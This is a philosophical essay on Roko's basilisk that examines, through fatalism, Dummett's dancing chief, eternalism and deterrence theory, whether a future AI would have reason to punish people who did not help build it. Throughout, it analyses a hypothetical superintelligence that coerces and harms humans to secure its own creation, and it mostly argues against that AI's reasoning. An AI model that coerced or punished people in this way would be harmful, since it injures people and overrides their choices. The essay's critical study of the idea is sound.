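# Whether a fixed future removes an AI's reason to threaten or punish

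## The two arguments and the terms they use

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. The punishment is supposed to give people today a reason to help. The thought experiment is named after the basilisk, a mythical reptile with a deadly glance, and Roko, the user who proposed it on the web forum LessWrong in 2010. Most of those who replied rejected the idea. The debate has drawn on much older debates about fate and deterrence.

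Suppose that in 2030 a hundred people could contribute money or work to building a certain AI, but only some of them do. In 2060 the AI exists, knows who did what, and is able to harm the people who did not help. The dates and numbers are arbitrary, but it matters that the help comes before any punishment.

### The fixed-future argument

A common reply is that by 2060 the matter is closed. Written out in full, the reasoning runs as follows.

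1. In 2060, when the AI could punish anyone, it already exists.
2. What people did in 2030 is past, and nothing the AI does in 2060 can have any effect on it.
3. Punishing people uses up energy, computing time and other resources that the AI could put to its other goals.
4. The only thing the AI could gain by punishing is more help in 2030.
5. An agent has a reason to pay a cost only if paying it brings about some gain.
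6. So the AI has no reason to punish anyone.

The conclusion depends on premises 4 and 5 as much as on the first three, though people tend to leave them out in conversation. Premise 4 excludes an AI that still needs people's obedience after 2060, which might punish to deter others, as a court may when it sentences a thief. It also excludes an AI that has punishment among its goals, perhaps because its makers put it there. Premise 5 ties reasons to effects, which is the central idea of causal decision theory, the rule that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value.

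People also make a broader version of the argument, in which both the past and the future are fixed, so nothing anyone does, including the AI, could make any difference. That is a much larger claim than premise 2, and it depends on a different meaning of "fixed".

### The distrust argument

The counter-reply begins with the people of 2030 and their opinion of one another.

1. Each person thinks that others may build an AI that will punish everyone who did not help.
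2. If such an AI comes to exist, it will harm those who did not help and spare those who did, and the harm is worse than the cost of helping.
3. Nobody can stop the others, or check that they have stopped.
4. So each person is safer as a helper than as a bystander.
5. So each person helps, and between them they build the AI, even if every one of them would have preferred that nobody build it.

The step to line 4 depends on how likely the punishment is and how large the losses are. Suppose a person would lose 10 by helping and 100 by being punished, and let *p* be the chance that the others build the AI whatever she does. She expects to lose 100*p* as a bystander and is certain to lose 10 as a helper, so helping is the safer course only if *p* is above 0.1. If *p* is 0.02, for example, a bystander expects to lose only 2. The word "may" in premise 1 must therefore mean a probability higher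 than the loss from helping divided by the loss from punishment.

The conclusion could mean that people have a reason to build or support a coercive AI, or that the AI itself has a reason to coerce, and the two readings are easy to confuse. The claim about people depends on what they believe about each other, what they would lose by helping, and whether anyone knows how to build an AI that would reliably punish bystanders and leave helpers alone. People could have a reason to build such an AI even if it gained nothing by coercing anyone. The claim about the AI depends on its goals and how it reasons, which evidence about human suspicion can't settle.

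The fixed-future argument directly contradicts the claim about the AI. It bears less directly on the claim about people, because it only gives people grounds to doubt premise 2 of the distrust argument, the assumption that the AI would in fact punish. Someone who answers that the builders would design the AI to punish denies that more help in 2030 is the only thing punishment could gain, but she doesn't dispute anything about time.

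### What "fixed" can mean

*The past is fixed for the AI.* By 2060 each of the hundred people has either helped or not helped. *Foreknowledge and Free Will*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the name "necessity of the past" for the general principle that if an event occurred in the past, it is now necessary that it occurred then. *Fatalism*, in the same encyclopedia, distinguishes between altering the past and affecting it. To alter the past would be to make something that happened not have happened, which nearly everyone thinks is impossible. To affect the past would be to cause something to have happened, without undoing anything. A smaller majority thinks this is impossible too.

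Premise 2 of the fixed-future argument has to rule out two possibilities. One is that the AI's conduct in 2060 could turn someone who was a bystander in 2030 into a helper after the fact. The other is that its conduct could be part of the reason someone was a helper all along. The second would be enough without the first.

*Only one future will be actual.* Either the AI will exist in 2060 or it will not, and whichever is true is already true. This is the view meant by "fixed future". It fits well with eternalism, also known as the block universe, which holds that past, present and future events are equally real, much as distant places are as real as near ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fatalism explains that, on such a theory, there can be facts about the future for true predictions to match. It gives the example of someone who said in 1972 that the horse Red Rum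 would win the next year's Grand National. He was right when he said it, but nobody supposes that the win was therefore inevitable.

In *Fatalism as a Metaphysical Thesis*, Meyer compares claims about other times with claims about other places. If someone in Sydney correctly says it is raining in Milan, the weather in Milan makes the sentence true. Likewise, if someone in 2030 makes a true claim about 2060, events in 2060 make it true, and nothing in 2030 has to force those events to happen. Meyer distinguishes this view from determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together leave only one possible future.

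People disagree about how much any of this matters to the basilisk. In *Anti Basilisk*, a discussion on the forum of the AI company Numenta, one participant dismissed the block universe as philosophy without an empirical basis. This participant thought the relevant question was what limits apply to the predictions any conceivable AI could make.

*The future would be the same whatever we did.* This is fatalism. Craig (1998), in *Fatalism*, describes it as the view that what people choose makes no difference to what happens later, since events will turn out the same "whatever we think or do", and he finds it barely coherent on its face. *'Idle Argument' Essay* (2005) has it as the premise that if an event will occur, it will occur whether or not you perform some related act. (Philosophers also use the word for a neighbouring view, that nobody has the power to do anything other than what they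 actually do.)

An example shows how the last two meanings differ. Suppose that the AI will exist in 2060 if, and only if, at least 5 of the hundred people help in 2030, and that 40 of them will help. Then exactly one future will happen, the AI exists in it, and "the AI will exist" is already true in 2030. But if only 3 people had helped, the AI would not have existed. For fatalism to be true as well, the AI would have to exist however many people helped. Meyer sums up the difference as "won't isn't can't". Since antiquity, some philosophers have tried to show that if only one future will happen, fatalism follows. The broad version of the fixed-future argument depends on such an argument succeeding, while the numbered version depends only on the past being fixed.

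### Influence, threats and punishment

Causal influence ordinarily runs from a cause to a later effect, as when a person sets an alarm at night and it wakes her in the morning. Retrocausal influence would run from a later cause to an earlier effect. A student is relying on retrocausal influence if she revises on Sunday to raise her mark in a test she sat on Friday.

Acausal influence is a correlation between decisions that do not cause one another. Suppose a commuter hears that the roads will be busy and decides to leave at six. Thousands of others have heard the same forecast and reason much as she does, so her decision is evidence that they will leave at six too. Her decision does not cause theirs, so "influence" is a loose word for this. An acausal incentive is a reason to act that comes from such a correlation. Causal decision theory gives it no weight, but it does count under evidential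 decision theory, the rule that one should choose the act that is the best news about the outcome.

Foresight works by ordinary causation, although it can look like influence from the future. A man who takes an umbrella because of the forecast he heard this morning would have taken it even if the afternoon had stayed dry. Likewise, a woman who helps in 2030 because she expects to be punished in 2060 if she doesn't is acting on an expectation she has in 2030, and she would do the same if that expectation were false.

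For that reason, a threat and a punishment need separate treatment. A threat is a plan to harm someone unless they comply, where carrying out the plan would also leave the threatener worse off. The punishment is the harm itself. Usually the same agent makes the threat and inflicts the punishment. For example, a landlord warns a tenant in May and sues in June. In the basilisk scenario, the AI does not exist in 2030 and cannot warn anyone, so people would have to work out for themselves what it would do. The threat is credible if they have good reason to expect the AI to carry it out. People sometimes make their threats credible by precommitment, which means binding themselves in advance to an act they would otherwise have no reason to perform when the time comes. An AI cannot bind itself before it exists, though its builders might try to bind it.

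In an invented example, each helper is worth 5 to the AI, and the AI loses 1 for each bystander it punishes. If people in 2030 expect punishment, 40 of the hundred help; otherwise, 10 do.

| What people expected in 2030 | The AI punishes in 2060 | The AI does not punish |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment (40 help, 60 do not) | 200 − 60 = 140 | 200 |
| No punishment (10 help, 90 do not) | 50 − 90 = −40 | 50 |

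In each row of the table, the AI does better if it does not punish, by 60 if people expected punishment and by 90 if they did not. The fixed-future argument is a comparison within a row, because by 2060 people's expectations are in the past. But an AI that punishes, and was expected to, gets 140, while an AI that does not punish, and was not expected to, gets 50. Anyone who thinks the AI has a reason to punish must be comparing those two figures, and must then explain how the AI's conduct in 2060 could be tied to what people expected thirty years earlier. Retrocausal influence would tie them, if it existed. An acausal connection might do so without backward causation. The expectation alone does not, because an AI that people feared gets the best result in the table, 200, by leaving them alone.

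### The prisoner's dilemma

Defenders of the distrust argument often liken it to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), last revised in 2025, traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, an American research institute. In early 1950 they had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times. Albert Tucker later added the story of two suspects in separate cells, each of whom can confess or stay silent. In the table, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

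| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 10, 10 | 0, 15 |
| **A defects** | 15, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 10 by cooperating and 15 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting in both cases, so defection strictly dominates cooperation. B faces the same payoffs and reasons in the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 10 each by cooperating.

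The same result holds if A is unsure what B will do. Let *q* be the probability that B cooperates. A can expect 10*q* from cooperating and 15*q* + (1 − *q*) from defecting, so defecting is better by 1 + 4*q*, which is positive for every *q* from 0 to 1. This calculation assumes that *q* is the same whichever move A makes. If A were certain that B would make the same move, as a perfect copy of A might, A would get 10 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

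Distrust plays little part here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the game notes that the reasoning requires only that each player know their own payoffs. A player who fully trusts the other still gains 5 by defecting.

To put the distrust argument into this form, let "cooperate" mean refusing to build the punishing AI and "defect" mean helping to build it. The argument's premises imply that a person is better off helping if others are building it, as 1 is better than 0. The form also requires that a person be better off building it even if everyone else refused, as 15 is better than 10, but that needs a further premise, for instance that the AI would serve whoever built it alone. Without one, people may instead be in an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each prefers to refrain as long as the others do. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that this game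 has two stable outcomes, while the prisoner's dilemma has one.

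## Whether a fixed future makes acting pointless: from the ancient idle argument to Dummett in 1964

The broad version of the fixed-future argument needs a step from "only one future will happen" to "nothing anyone does makes a difference". The classic attempt at that step is in chapter 9 of *De Interpretatione*, a work on language and logic by Aristotle (384–322 BC). In Hugh Rice's version, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fatalism, one person says in 1900 that a sea battle will take place on 1 January 2100, and another says that it will not. One of them is right. According to the argument, if it is already true in 1900 that the battle will take place, then the battle is already inevitable and nobody can prevent it. The argument doesn't depend on anyone making the prediction, so it applies to every event. Aristotle noted that people would then have no need to deliberate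 or to take trouble over anything.

Aristotle was sure the conclusion was false. A cloak may wear out in the end, he remarked, but until then someone could still cut it up. On the most common reading, he avoided the conclusion by denying that "there will be a sea battle tomorrow" is either true or false today. Anyone who believes in a fixed future can't deny this, because on that view facts about the future already hold.

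According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, Carneades, a sceptic of the second century BC, accepted that every prediction is true or false but denied that its truth makes anything inevitable. Suppose a man develops cancer, goes for treatment and recovers. "He will recover" was true all along, but the treatment cured him, and he went for it because he decided to. People already think this way about the past. If a couple adopted a child in 1968, that event makes it true today that they did, whether or not anyone remembers it.

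### The idle argument and the co-fated reply

Aristotle's remark about deliberation became a separate argument. Philosophers called it the idle argument, or lazy argument, because anyone who accepted it would do nothing. The Roman statesman Cicero reports it in *On Fate*, which the website The Logic Museum publishes in Latin and English.

1. If you are fated to recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
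2. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. You are fated either to recover or not to recover.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero adds that the argument works without the word "fated". It could begin instead with "if it has been true from all eternity that you will recover", and the rest would follow as before. A fixed future is therefore enough to start the argument, without any appeal to destiny or the gods.

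Chrysippus (c. 280–206 BC), who led the Stoic school of philosophy, believed that fate governs everything that happens, so he had to accept the third premise. He objected instead to the words "whether or not". Some events, he said, are simple: if Socrates is to die on a certain day, he will die that day whatever he does. Others are complex, because they depend on other events. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, he must still sleep with a woman to have him. Likewise, if Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, he must have an opponent. The patient's recovery is also complex. She may be fated both to call the doctor and to recover because she called. In that case the two events are "co-fated", and calling is not pointless, because her recovery depends on it.

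Rice thinks this reply is exactly right as an answer to the argument's conclusion, but he adds that it isn't at all clear where the version without "fated" goes wrong. This is partly because the first premise can mean two things. It may mean that the patient would recover with or without the doctor, which is false if only the doctor can save her. Or it may mean only that she will recover, which is true of anyone who is going to recover, but her recovery may still depend on the doctor.

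Another form of the argument doesn't use "whether or not". Suppose recovery is worth 100 to the patient and the doctor charges 10.

| | She calls the doctor | She does not call |
|---|---|---|
| She will recover | 90 | 100 |
| She will not recover | −10 | 0 |

The argument for not calling is that one of the two rows is already true of her, and in each she is 10 better off if she doesn't call. This comparison takes the row as given, so it can go wrong when her decision affects which row she ends up in. Suppose the doctor would raise her chance of recovery from 0.3 to 0.9. Then she can expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 if she calls and 30 if she doesn't. If the illness is instead untreatable and her chance is 0.3 either way, she can expect 20 if she calls and 30 if she doesn't, so comparing within the rows gives the right advice.

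Exactly one future will happen in both cases, but the doctor can help in only one of them. The AI's choice in 2060 can be laid out the same way, with people's expectations in 2030 as the rows. The argument against punishing compares the figures within a row. That comparison is sound if the AI's conduct doesn't influence what people expected in 2030, but this doesn't follow from there being only one future.

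Carneades, a critic of Chrysippus, argued that if antecedent causes link all events, everything happens by necessity and nothing is in our power, which he thought plainly untrue. The Stoics answered that people's choices can matter even if they lack the power to choose between opposite courses. A man who weighs a job offer and accepts it may have been bound to accept, but his acceptance still depended on how he thought about the offer, because his deliberation was one of its causes. Another critic, Alexander of Aphrodisias, defended Aristotle against the Stoics several centuries later. Many scholars think he misunderstood them, but *Alexander of Aphrodisias’ Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) defends one of his versions of the idle argument as a fair objection.

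The answer about the AI does not depend on this dispute about power. A causal reason to act requires only that the choice produce results that would not have happened without it. A computer program's choice may do this even if the program could not have chosen otherwise.

### Dummett's air raid and the dancing chief

Two thousand years later, the British philosopher Michael Dummett (1964), in *Bringing About the Past*, used the idle argument to test a different belief, that it is absurd to try to affect the past. His example is set in London during the bombing of the Second World War, when, Dummett recalls, the argument was very popular. As a man sets off for the shelter after the siren sounds, a fatalist tells him that either a bomb is going to kill him tonight or it is not. If it is, his precautions will fail, and if it is not, they are unnecessary. People even applied this to individual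 bombs, saying that a bomb either "had my number on it" or did not.

Dummett accepts part of the fatalist's argument. Suppose that the man is going to survive. Then "if you take no precautions, you will survive" is true in a weak sense of "if", simply because he will survive. But in that same sense, "if you take no precautions, a bomb will kill you" can also be true, as long as he does in fact take precautions. So the fatalist's statement, even when true, doesn't conflict with the claim that the shelter will save the man's life.

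Dummett then turned to the past. He imagined a tribe that sends its young men on a lion hunt to prove their courage. They travel for two days, hunt for two and travel back for two, and observers who go with them report to the chief on how they behaved. The chief believes that his dancing makes the young men brave, and he dances for all six days, including the last two, when the hunt is already over. Even people who think all the dancing is useless will feel that dancing on the last two days is absurd in a special way, and Dummett asks how one could get the chief to see this.

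The obvious objection to the chief's dancing is that the young men have already been either brave or cowardly. If they were brave, he doesn't need to dance, and if they were cowardly, dancing won't help. This is the fatalist's argument applied to the past instead of the future, so the chief can give the same answer as the man with the shelter. He can grant that, in the weak sense, the men were brave even if he doesn't dance. But it may also be true that if he doesn't dance, they were not brave, and he has evidence for that. An earlier chief danced for only four days, with disastrous results. This chief has twice fallen ill after the fourth day, and both times the young men turned out to have behaved badly.

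Dummett concedes that the reply sounds sophistical, but he insists that it can't be if the reply to the fatalist was good, since the two replies are exactly alike. So far he has shown only that "it has already happened or it has not" is no better an argument about the past than "it will happen or it will not" is about the future. He hasn't shown that the chief's dancing works.

### When acting for the sake of a past event could make sense

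The next challenge, a better one, is to have the chief dance after the observers have come home and reported that the young men were cowards. If he dances, dancing does not guarantee bravery. If he finds that he cannot dance, it looks as though the men's bravery makes his dancing possible, and he should treat his attempts to dance as a way of finding out what happened.

No similar test exists for ordinary action. We can't ask someone to try a remedy on an occasion when we know it will fail, because we usually can't identify such an occasion without knowing what he is going to do.

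Dummett shows that the chief's belief in his dance could still survive the test. Sometimes he dances and the men really had been cowards, but he never claimed that the dance worked every time. Sometimes an ordinary accident, such as a snake bite or an attack by a neighbouring tribe, stops him from dancing. Sometimes he dances, and it later comes out that someone had bribed the observers to lie. If the last sort of case happens often enough, the chief can go on believing in his dance, but he can no longer trust the observers' reports independently of whether he is going to dance.

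So there are three beliefs that nobody can hold together once the experiment has been run often enough:

- doing a certain act makes it more likely that a certain earlier event took place;
- the agent can do the act or not, as he chooses;
- the agent can find out whether the event took place independently of whether he intends to do the act.

Dummett thought that someone who gave up the third belief could sensibly speak of acting in order that something should have happened. He need not give it up entirely, as long as his intention to act makes the event more likely than it would otherwise be, even when he has grounds for thinking that it did not take place. Most people would rather give up either of the other two beliefs. Dummett calls their attachment to the third a prejudice, and he could find no argument that would force the chief to share it.

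An example with invented figures shows how much depends on the observers' reports. In it, the young men are brave on 80 per cent of hunts when the chief dances for the last two days, and on 30 per cent when he does not. The table gives the chance that they were brave when the observers have reported cowardice, assuming that the dance does not affect how often the observers are right.

| How often the observers are right | He dances after the report | He does not dance |
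|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| 99 per cent | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 100 per cent | 0 | 0 |

The chief has some reason to dance if the observers are poor, very little if they are good, and none if they are perfect, however strong the connection between dancing and bravery in the cases where he doesn't know whether the men were brave.

### Objections to Dummett

The philosopher Max Black published the best-known objection, which became known as the bilking argument, in 1956, eight years before Dummett's article. *Bilking the bilking argument* (Roache, 2009) describes it as waiting for the earlier event to occur and then intervening to prevent the later one that is supposed to have caused it. In Black's example, as recounted in the 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001), the magician Houdini predicts how a coin will land before anyone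 tosses it. He is nearly always right, so one might suspect that the toss causes the prediction. But once he has spoken, anyone can pocket the coin or place it the other way up, in which case the toss cannot have caused his prediction.

The same entry gives two replies. The first is that when somebody pockets the coin, something else must have caused the prediction, which leaves open what causes it when nobody interferes. The second is that if the toss really does cause the prediction, everyone who tries to prevent the toss will fail. This is hard to believe of coins, but less so of physical processes that nobody can control. Dummett's treatment of the chief gives a third reply, in which the chief can interfere as often as he likes but has to doubt his information about what has already happened.

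In *Michael Dummett, Reasons to Act, and Bringing About the Past*, Garrett (2020) finds two sceptical arguments in Dummett's article against the rationality of trying to bring about past events. Garrett thinks Dummett successfully answered only one.

The weak sense of "if" also fails to distinguish what saved someone from what merely accompanied his survival. "If you take no precautions, a bomb will kill you" is true, in this sense, of everyone who does take precautions, whether or not a bomb falls nearby. By that standard, a man who hums on his way to the shelter and survives was saved by the humming too. To say that the shelter saved him and the humming did not, we need the stronger claim that he would have died if he had stayed at home. Dummett avoided such claims because he thought their meaning was notoriously hard to explain.

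In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis defined causation in terms of counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. On his account, one event depends causally on another if the first would not have occurred without the second. To judge this, we consider the possible situation that lacks the second event but is otherwise most like the actual one, usually by keeping history the same up to the time of that event. This method gives the result most people expect, that if the chief had stopped dancing on the fifth day, the hunt on the third and fourth would have gone just as it did. But because the method holds the past constant, it would rule out backward causation even in a world where the evidence strongly favoured it, which the encyclopedia's entry on backward causation treats as a difficulty for Lewis's account.

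A last worry is that the chief's dancing may be a sign that the hunt went well without having any influence over it. Suppose that he tends to dance for six days in years when the whole tribe is healthy, and that healthy young men are braver. Dummett's requirement that the chief can dance whenever he chooses partly answers this worry, because he could let a coin toss decide, and a link that ran only through health would then disappear. A link that survived this test would be much harder to dismiss. Newcomb's problem, first published five years after Dummett's article, is about whether an act's being a sign of a good outcome is ever a reason to do it.

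### Why eternalism does not entail fatalism

Eternalism might seem to support fatalism where the idle argument failed. If the events of 2060 are as real as those of 2030, they may seem to be already there, so that no one can affect them.

Philosophers usually set eternalism against two rivals. Presentists hold that only present things exist, and growing-block theorists hold that the past and present exist but the future does not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that for an eternalist, "now" works rather like "here", picking out the speaker's position in time without marking that time as more real than others. The comparison also shows why it is wrong to describe future events as "already sitting there". Events in 2060 exist in 2060, and are no more located in 2030 than rain in Milan is located in Sydney.

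Whatever happens in 2060 has causes, and those causes are in the block too. In the earlier example, 40 people help and the AI exists, but it would not have existed with only 3 helpers. That claim is true even though a complete history of that world would not include a case with 3 helpers. By Lewis's method, it is true because the AI does not exist in the situation that has 3 helpers but is otherwise most like the actual one. Eternalism is a claim about which events exist. Fatalism requires a further claim, which eternalism does not include, that those events would have existed whatever came before them.

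Some of the remaining unease comes from the word "change". People suppose that if the future exists, nobody can change it. In one sense that is right, but it is equally right on every other view of time. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on backward causation points out, nobody thinks a cause makes the future different from what it will be. A cause makes the future what it will be, and without it the future would have been different. A woman who helps to build the AI in 2030 is part of the reason why there is an AI in 2060, though there was never a different 2060 for her to replace.

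Recent philosophers have mostly asked the harder question of whether people in a block universe can have libertarian free will, the strong kind that excludes determinism. Balaguer and Chan, in *How We Could Have Libertarian Free Will* (2025), argue that it is compatible with eternalism, and even with a God who infallibly knows the future. If the future exists, an omniscient God would know what people decide there, but they could still be the ones who decide it. *Libertarian freedom in an eternalist world?* is more cautious, and finds no convincing reason to think that eternalism would take away people's freedom, as its author's students worry it would. Effingham's *Ethics death and the block universe*, written for a general audience, argues against the hopeless fatalism that people often associate with eternalism.

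Not everyone agrees. *There is no free will in Einstein's universe*, an article on the Institute of Art and Ideas website, argues that the block universe follows from relativity and should make us live very differently. SIUE's university lecture notes, *Fatalism and Tenseless time*, include the claim that the best argument for fatalism depends on a view of time close to eternalism. Brian Garrett, in *Fatalism: A Dialogue* (2018), agrees that eternalism does not imply fatalism, but thinks that eternalists must then deny something intuitive about what a traveller to the past cannot do. Most people would say that a man who travels back to kill his grandfather, then a boy, can't do it, because the grandfather survived. But if the mere fact that something did not happen shows that a visitor to 1930 cannot do it, then the mere fact that something will not happen would seem to show that nobody in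 2030 can do it either.

These disagreements are largely about what people *can* do. Whether their acts make a difference is a less demanding question, but a complete list of everything that ever happens would not answer it, because the list would not show which events depend on which.

### The AI's reasons in a single future

Suppose the AI of 2060 applied the idle argument to its power supply. Either the supply will fail next winter or it won't. If it will, repairs are useless, and if it won't, they are unnecessary, so the AI has no reason to make them. The same reasoning applies to everything else the AI might do, so if a fixed future removed its reason to punish, it would also remove its reason to do anything else.

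Fatalist reasoning would also remove the AI's reason not to punish. Part of the case against punishing is that it wastes energy and computing time. But on fatalist reasoning, the AI will either have enough energy for its other goals or not, regardless of how much it saves. Nor would people in 2030 have any reason to help, to refuse, or to try to stop one another. The broad version of the fixed-future argument therefore can't support the claim that the AI would do better to leave people alone.

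Anyone who wants to keep that conclusion has to explain why punishment is pointless when repairs are not. The natural explanation is that repairs are meant to affect what happens next winter, whereas the punishment is meant to affect what people did thirty years ago, which the AI cannot influence. This explanation is good, but it is premise 2 of the numbered argument, and the claim that only one future will happen adds nothing to it.

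The American philosopher Richard Taylor argued in 1962 that the past and the future do not differ in this way. If there was no sea battle yesterday, and the papers print the truth, I have no power to read a headline that reports one. By the same reasoning, if there will be no battle tomorrow, an admiral has no power to give an order that would lead to one. Rice answers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the lack of a necessary condition takes away someone's power only when he could not bring that condition about. The admiral could bring about tomorrow's battle by ordering it, but the newspaper reader can do nothing about yesterday's. Roughly like the admiral, the AI in 2060 can affect its power supply, but like the reader, it can do nothing about the help people gave in 2030.

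Rice mentions several accounts of why no one can affect the past. Some philosophers hold that the past is real and the future is not, so only the future remains open. Others hold that the direction of causation gives time its direction, and others that no further explanation is possible. An eternalist can't use the first explanation, because eternalism treats the future as real. Eternalism also removes one obstacle to backward causation. According to the encyclopedia's entry on backward causation, a future event could cause a present one only if the future event exists, so backward causation requires a block universe. Appealing to the block universe therefore doesn't show that the AI can't affect its past, since this is the one theory of time on which it conceivably could. That doesn't make backward causation likely, because no known phenomenon seems to require it, although physicists and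 philosophers have sometimes invoked it to explain results in quantum mechanics.

*Freedom vs. Eternalism* (2023) discusses a proposal with a similar difficulty. In 2002, the philosopher Carl Hoefer suggested that determinism seems to threaten freedom only because we assume that the past fixes the future and never the reverse. He thought that in a static block universe we can drop that assumption and treat our own acts as a starting point. The paper objects to this approach. Whether or not its objections succeed, someone who adopted Hoefer's view to escape fatalism would need another reason to say that what the AI does in 2060 has no bearing on 2030.

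A defender of the basilisk might borrow Chrysippus's reply and claim that the help in 2030 and the punishment in 2060 are fated together. Both may well belong to the one history that happens. But Chrysippus also relied on the fact that the patient would not recover without the doctor. The parallel claim is that fewer than 40 people would have helped if the AI had later spared the bystanders. If those people acted on an expectation they already had in 2030 and would have had anyway, the claim is false, because the AI would have received the same help.

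Dummett touches on a way in which a later act might influence an earlier one. Before he comes to the air raid, he describes a father who hears that a ship sank two hours ago with few survivors, and who prays that his son was among them. The father is asking God to have saved his son at the time, not to undo a drowning, and if God knew beforehand that the prayer was coming, God could have acted on it. Dummett notes that if humans could have such foreknowledge, a person might likewise do something so that someone earlier would have known he would do it and been influenced by that knowledge, but he chooses not to pursue the idea. The basilisk needs something very close to this, with the AI in place of the father and the people of 2030 in place of God.

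Dummett's remarks about the father and the chief count against the AI having a reason to punish. Once the father is convinced that the list of survivors is correct and his son is not on it, he stops praying. The AI already knows who helped and who did not, so when it punishes a bystander, it is like a chief who dances after a report he has no reason to doubt. In the table above, dancing gains the chief nothing in that case. The AI could also carry out Black's test itself. After learning that 40 people helped, it could spare all 60 bystanders, and if it did, punishment could not have caused the 40 to help.

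The remaining case is an AI that had poor records, or that decided how it would treat bystanders before looking at any. Its position would be closer to that of the chief on the fifth day, who does not yet know how the hunt went. It would still need reason to think that its conduct was correlated with people's earlier behaviour, and the chief at least had a history of past hunts to consult.

### Block time on the Numenta forum

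Later in *Anti Basilisk*, the discussion on Numenta's forum, participants disagreed about whether block time mattered to the basilisk. The participant who had dismissed it as philosophy added that general relativity makes many testable predictions, but none about whether the past and future are real. Another replied that the leading edge of physics is often untestable until someone develops the instruments, and declined to argue further.

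The debate over block time does not have to be settled, because either way people's acts have effects and the AI has no known influence on 2030.

The sceptic about block time then argued that the world is not deterministic, since nobody can predict the next click of a Geiger counter. This doesn't rule out a fixed future. Either the counter will click in the next second or it will not, and one of those statements can be true even if nobody can know which. The argument also does little to weaken the basilisk because, as another participant pointed out, Roko's argument requires only that people in the past can be confident of how the future AI will respond to what they do. During a thunderstorm, one can be confident that lightning will strike without knowing when or where. This participant thought that nobody alive today could have that much confidence about an AI that does not exist yet. That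 objection concerns the threat's credibility and doesn't depend on the nature of time.

The thread also includes the flat claim that no AI can change the past. This is true but not enough for the argument against punishing. Dummett's chief would agree that the past can't be changed, since he hopes only to influence it. Answering him requires denying that later acts can influence earlier events at all. The participants who cited physics against changing the past did not distinguish changing it from influencing it.

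One of them also argued, more practically, that an AI able to reach into its own past would do better to give its builders its source code than to threaten them. This is a fair objection to a basilisk that can send messages back in time. It is weaker against the chief's kind of influence, because his dancing can at most make the young men's bravery more likely, and he can't use it to tell them anything.

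## Threats carried out too late to help: deterrence theory and Newcomb's problem, 1960 to 1984

During the Cold War, strategists had to explain why a country that had just suffered a nuclear attack would strike back. Retaliation could not undo the attack, and it might make things worse for the survivors. The threat might not deter an attacker who foresaw this. The AI of 2060 would face a clearer case of the same difficulty, because the conduct it might punish ended thirty years earlier.

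### Solving a threat backwards

In *Assure and Threaten*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1994) illustrates the problem with two farms on the same lane. The farmer nearer the public road is here called Ann, and her neighbour further down the lane is called Ben. They have always maintained the shared part of the lane together, but Ben now proposes to stop, since Ann will have to maintain it for her own use anyway. Ann threatens to let the lane fall into ruin if he stops. Gauthier only ranks the outcomes, so the figures in the table are invented.

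| What happens | Ann gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ben goes on helping | 8 | 6 |
| Ben stops and Ann maintains the lane alone | 3 | 10 |
| Ben stops and Ann lets the lane go | 0 | 0 |

Game theorists solve a game like this by backward induction, starting with the last decision and working back to the first. Ann decides last. If Ben has stopped, she gets 3 by maintaining the lane and 0 by letting it go, so she will maintain it. Ben can work this out, so he compares 10 with 6 and stops. Ann's threat is not credible, because carrying it out would hurt her and by then she would have nothing to gain from it. The threat would work only if Ben thought the chance *p* that she would let the lane go was above 0.4, because only then would his expected payoff from stopping, 10(1 − *p*), be less than 6.

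In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling explained how people get round this difficulty by changing their own later incentives before the other side moves. Suppose Ann signs a contract to pay a third neighbour 5 if she ever maintains the lane alone. Maintaining it alone would then leave her with −2, so she would rather let the lane go. If Ben knows about the contract, he goes on helping. Ann gets 8 and never has to pay, so she gains by making one of her own options worse.

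*Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) lists other results of this kind from Schelling and his colleagues. Someone who wants to deter others may do better by being irrational, having fewer options or lacking relevant information. She may also hand the decision to someone known to be vengeful, or to a machine that retaliates automatically.

All these methods depend on timing. Ann has to sign the contract and Ben has to hear about it before he decides. If she signs it after he has stopped, it can only cost her money.

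### Reputation and later rounds

Ann might have another reason to let the lane go if she had many neighbours and the others were watching. The German economist Reinhard Selten examined this possibility in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978). A chain store has branches in 20 towns. In one town after another, a local business decides whether to open a rival shop, knowing what happened in the earlier towns. If the business stays out, the store earns 5 and the business 1. If the business opens a shop, they earn 2 each if the store accepts the competition and 0 each if the store starts a price war.

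Backward induction implies that the store should accept competition in every town. In the twentieth town no rivals are left to frighten, so the store will accept competition. Everyone knows this, so a price war in the nineteenth town can't influence the twentieth, and the store will accept competition in both. The same reasoning applies to every town back to the first, so all 20 rivals open shops and the store earns 40. Yet it seems obvious that the store should fight the first few rivals to frighten off the rest. If it fought the first two, scared off the next 15 and accepted the last three, it would earn 75 + 6 = 81. Selten found no mistake in the backward reasoning, but he admitted that in the store's place he would fight.

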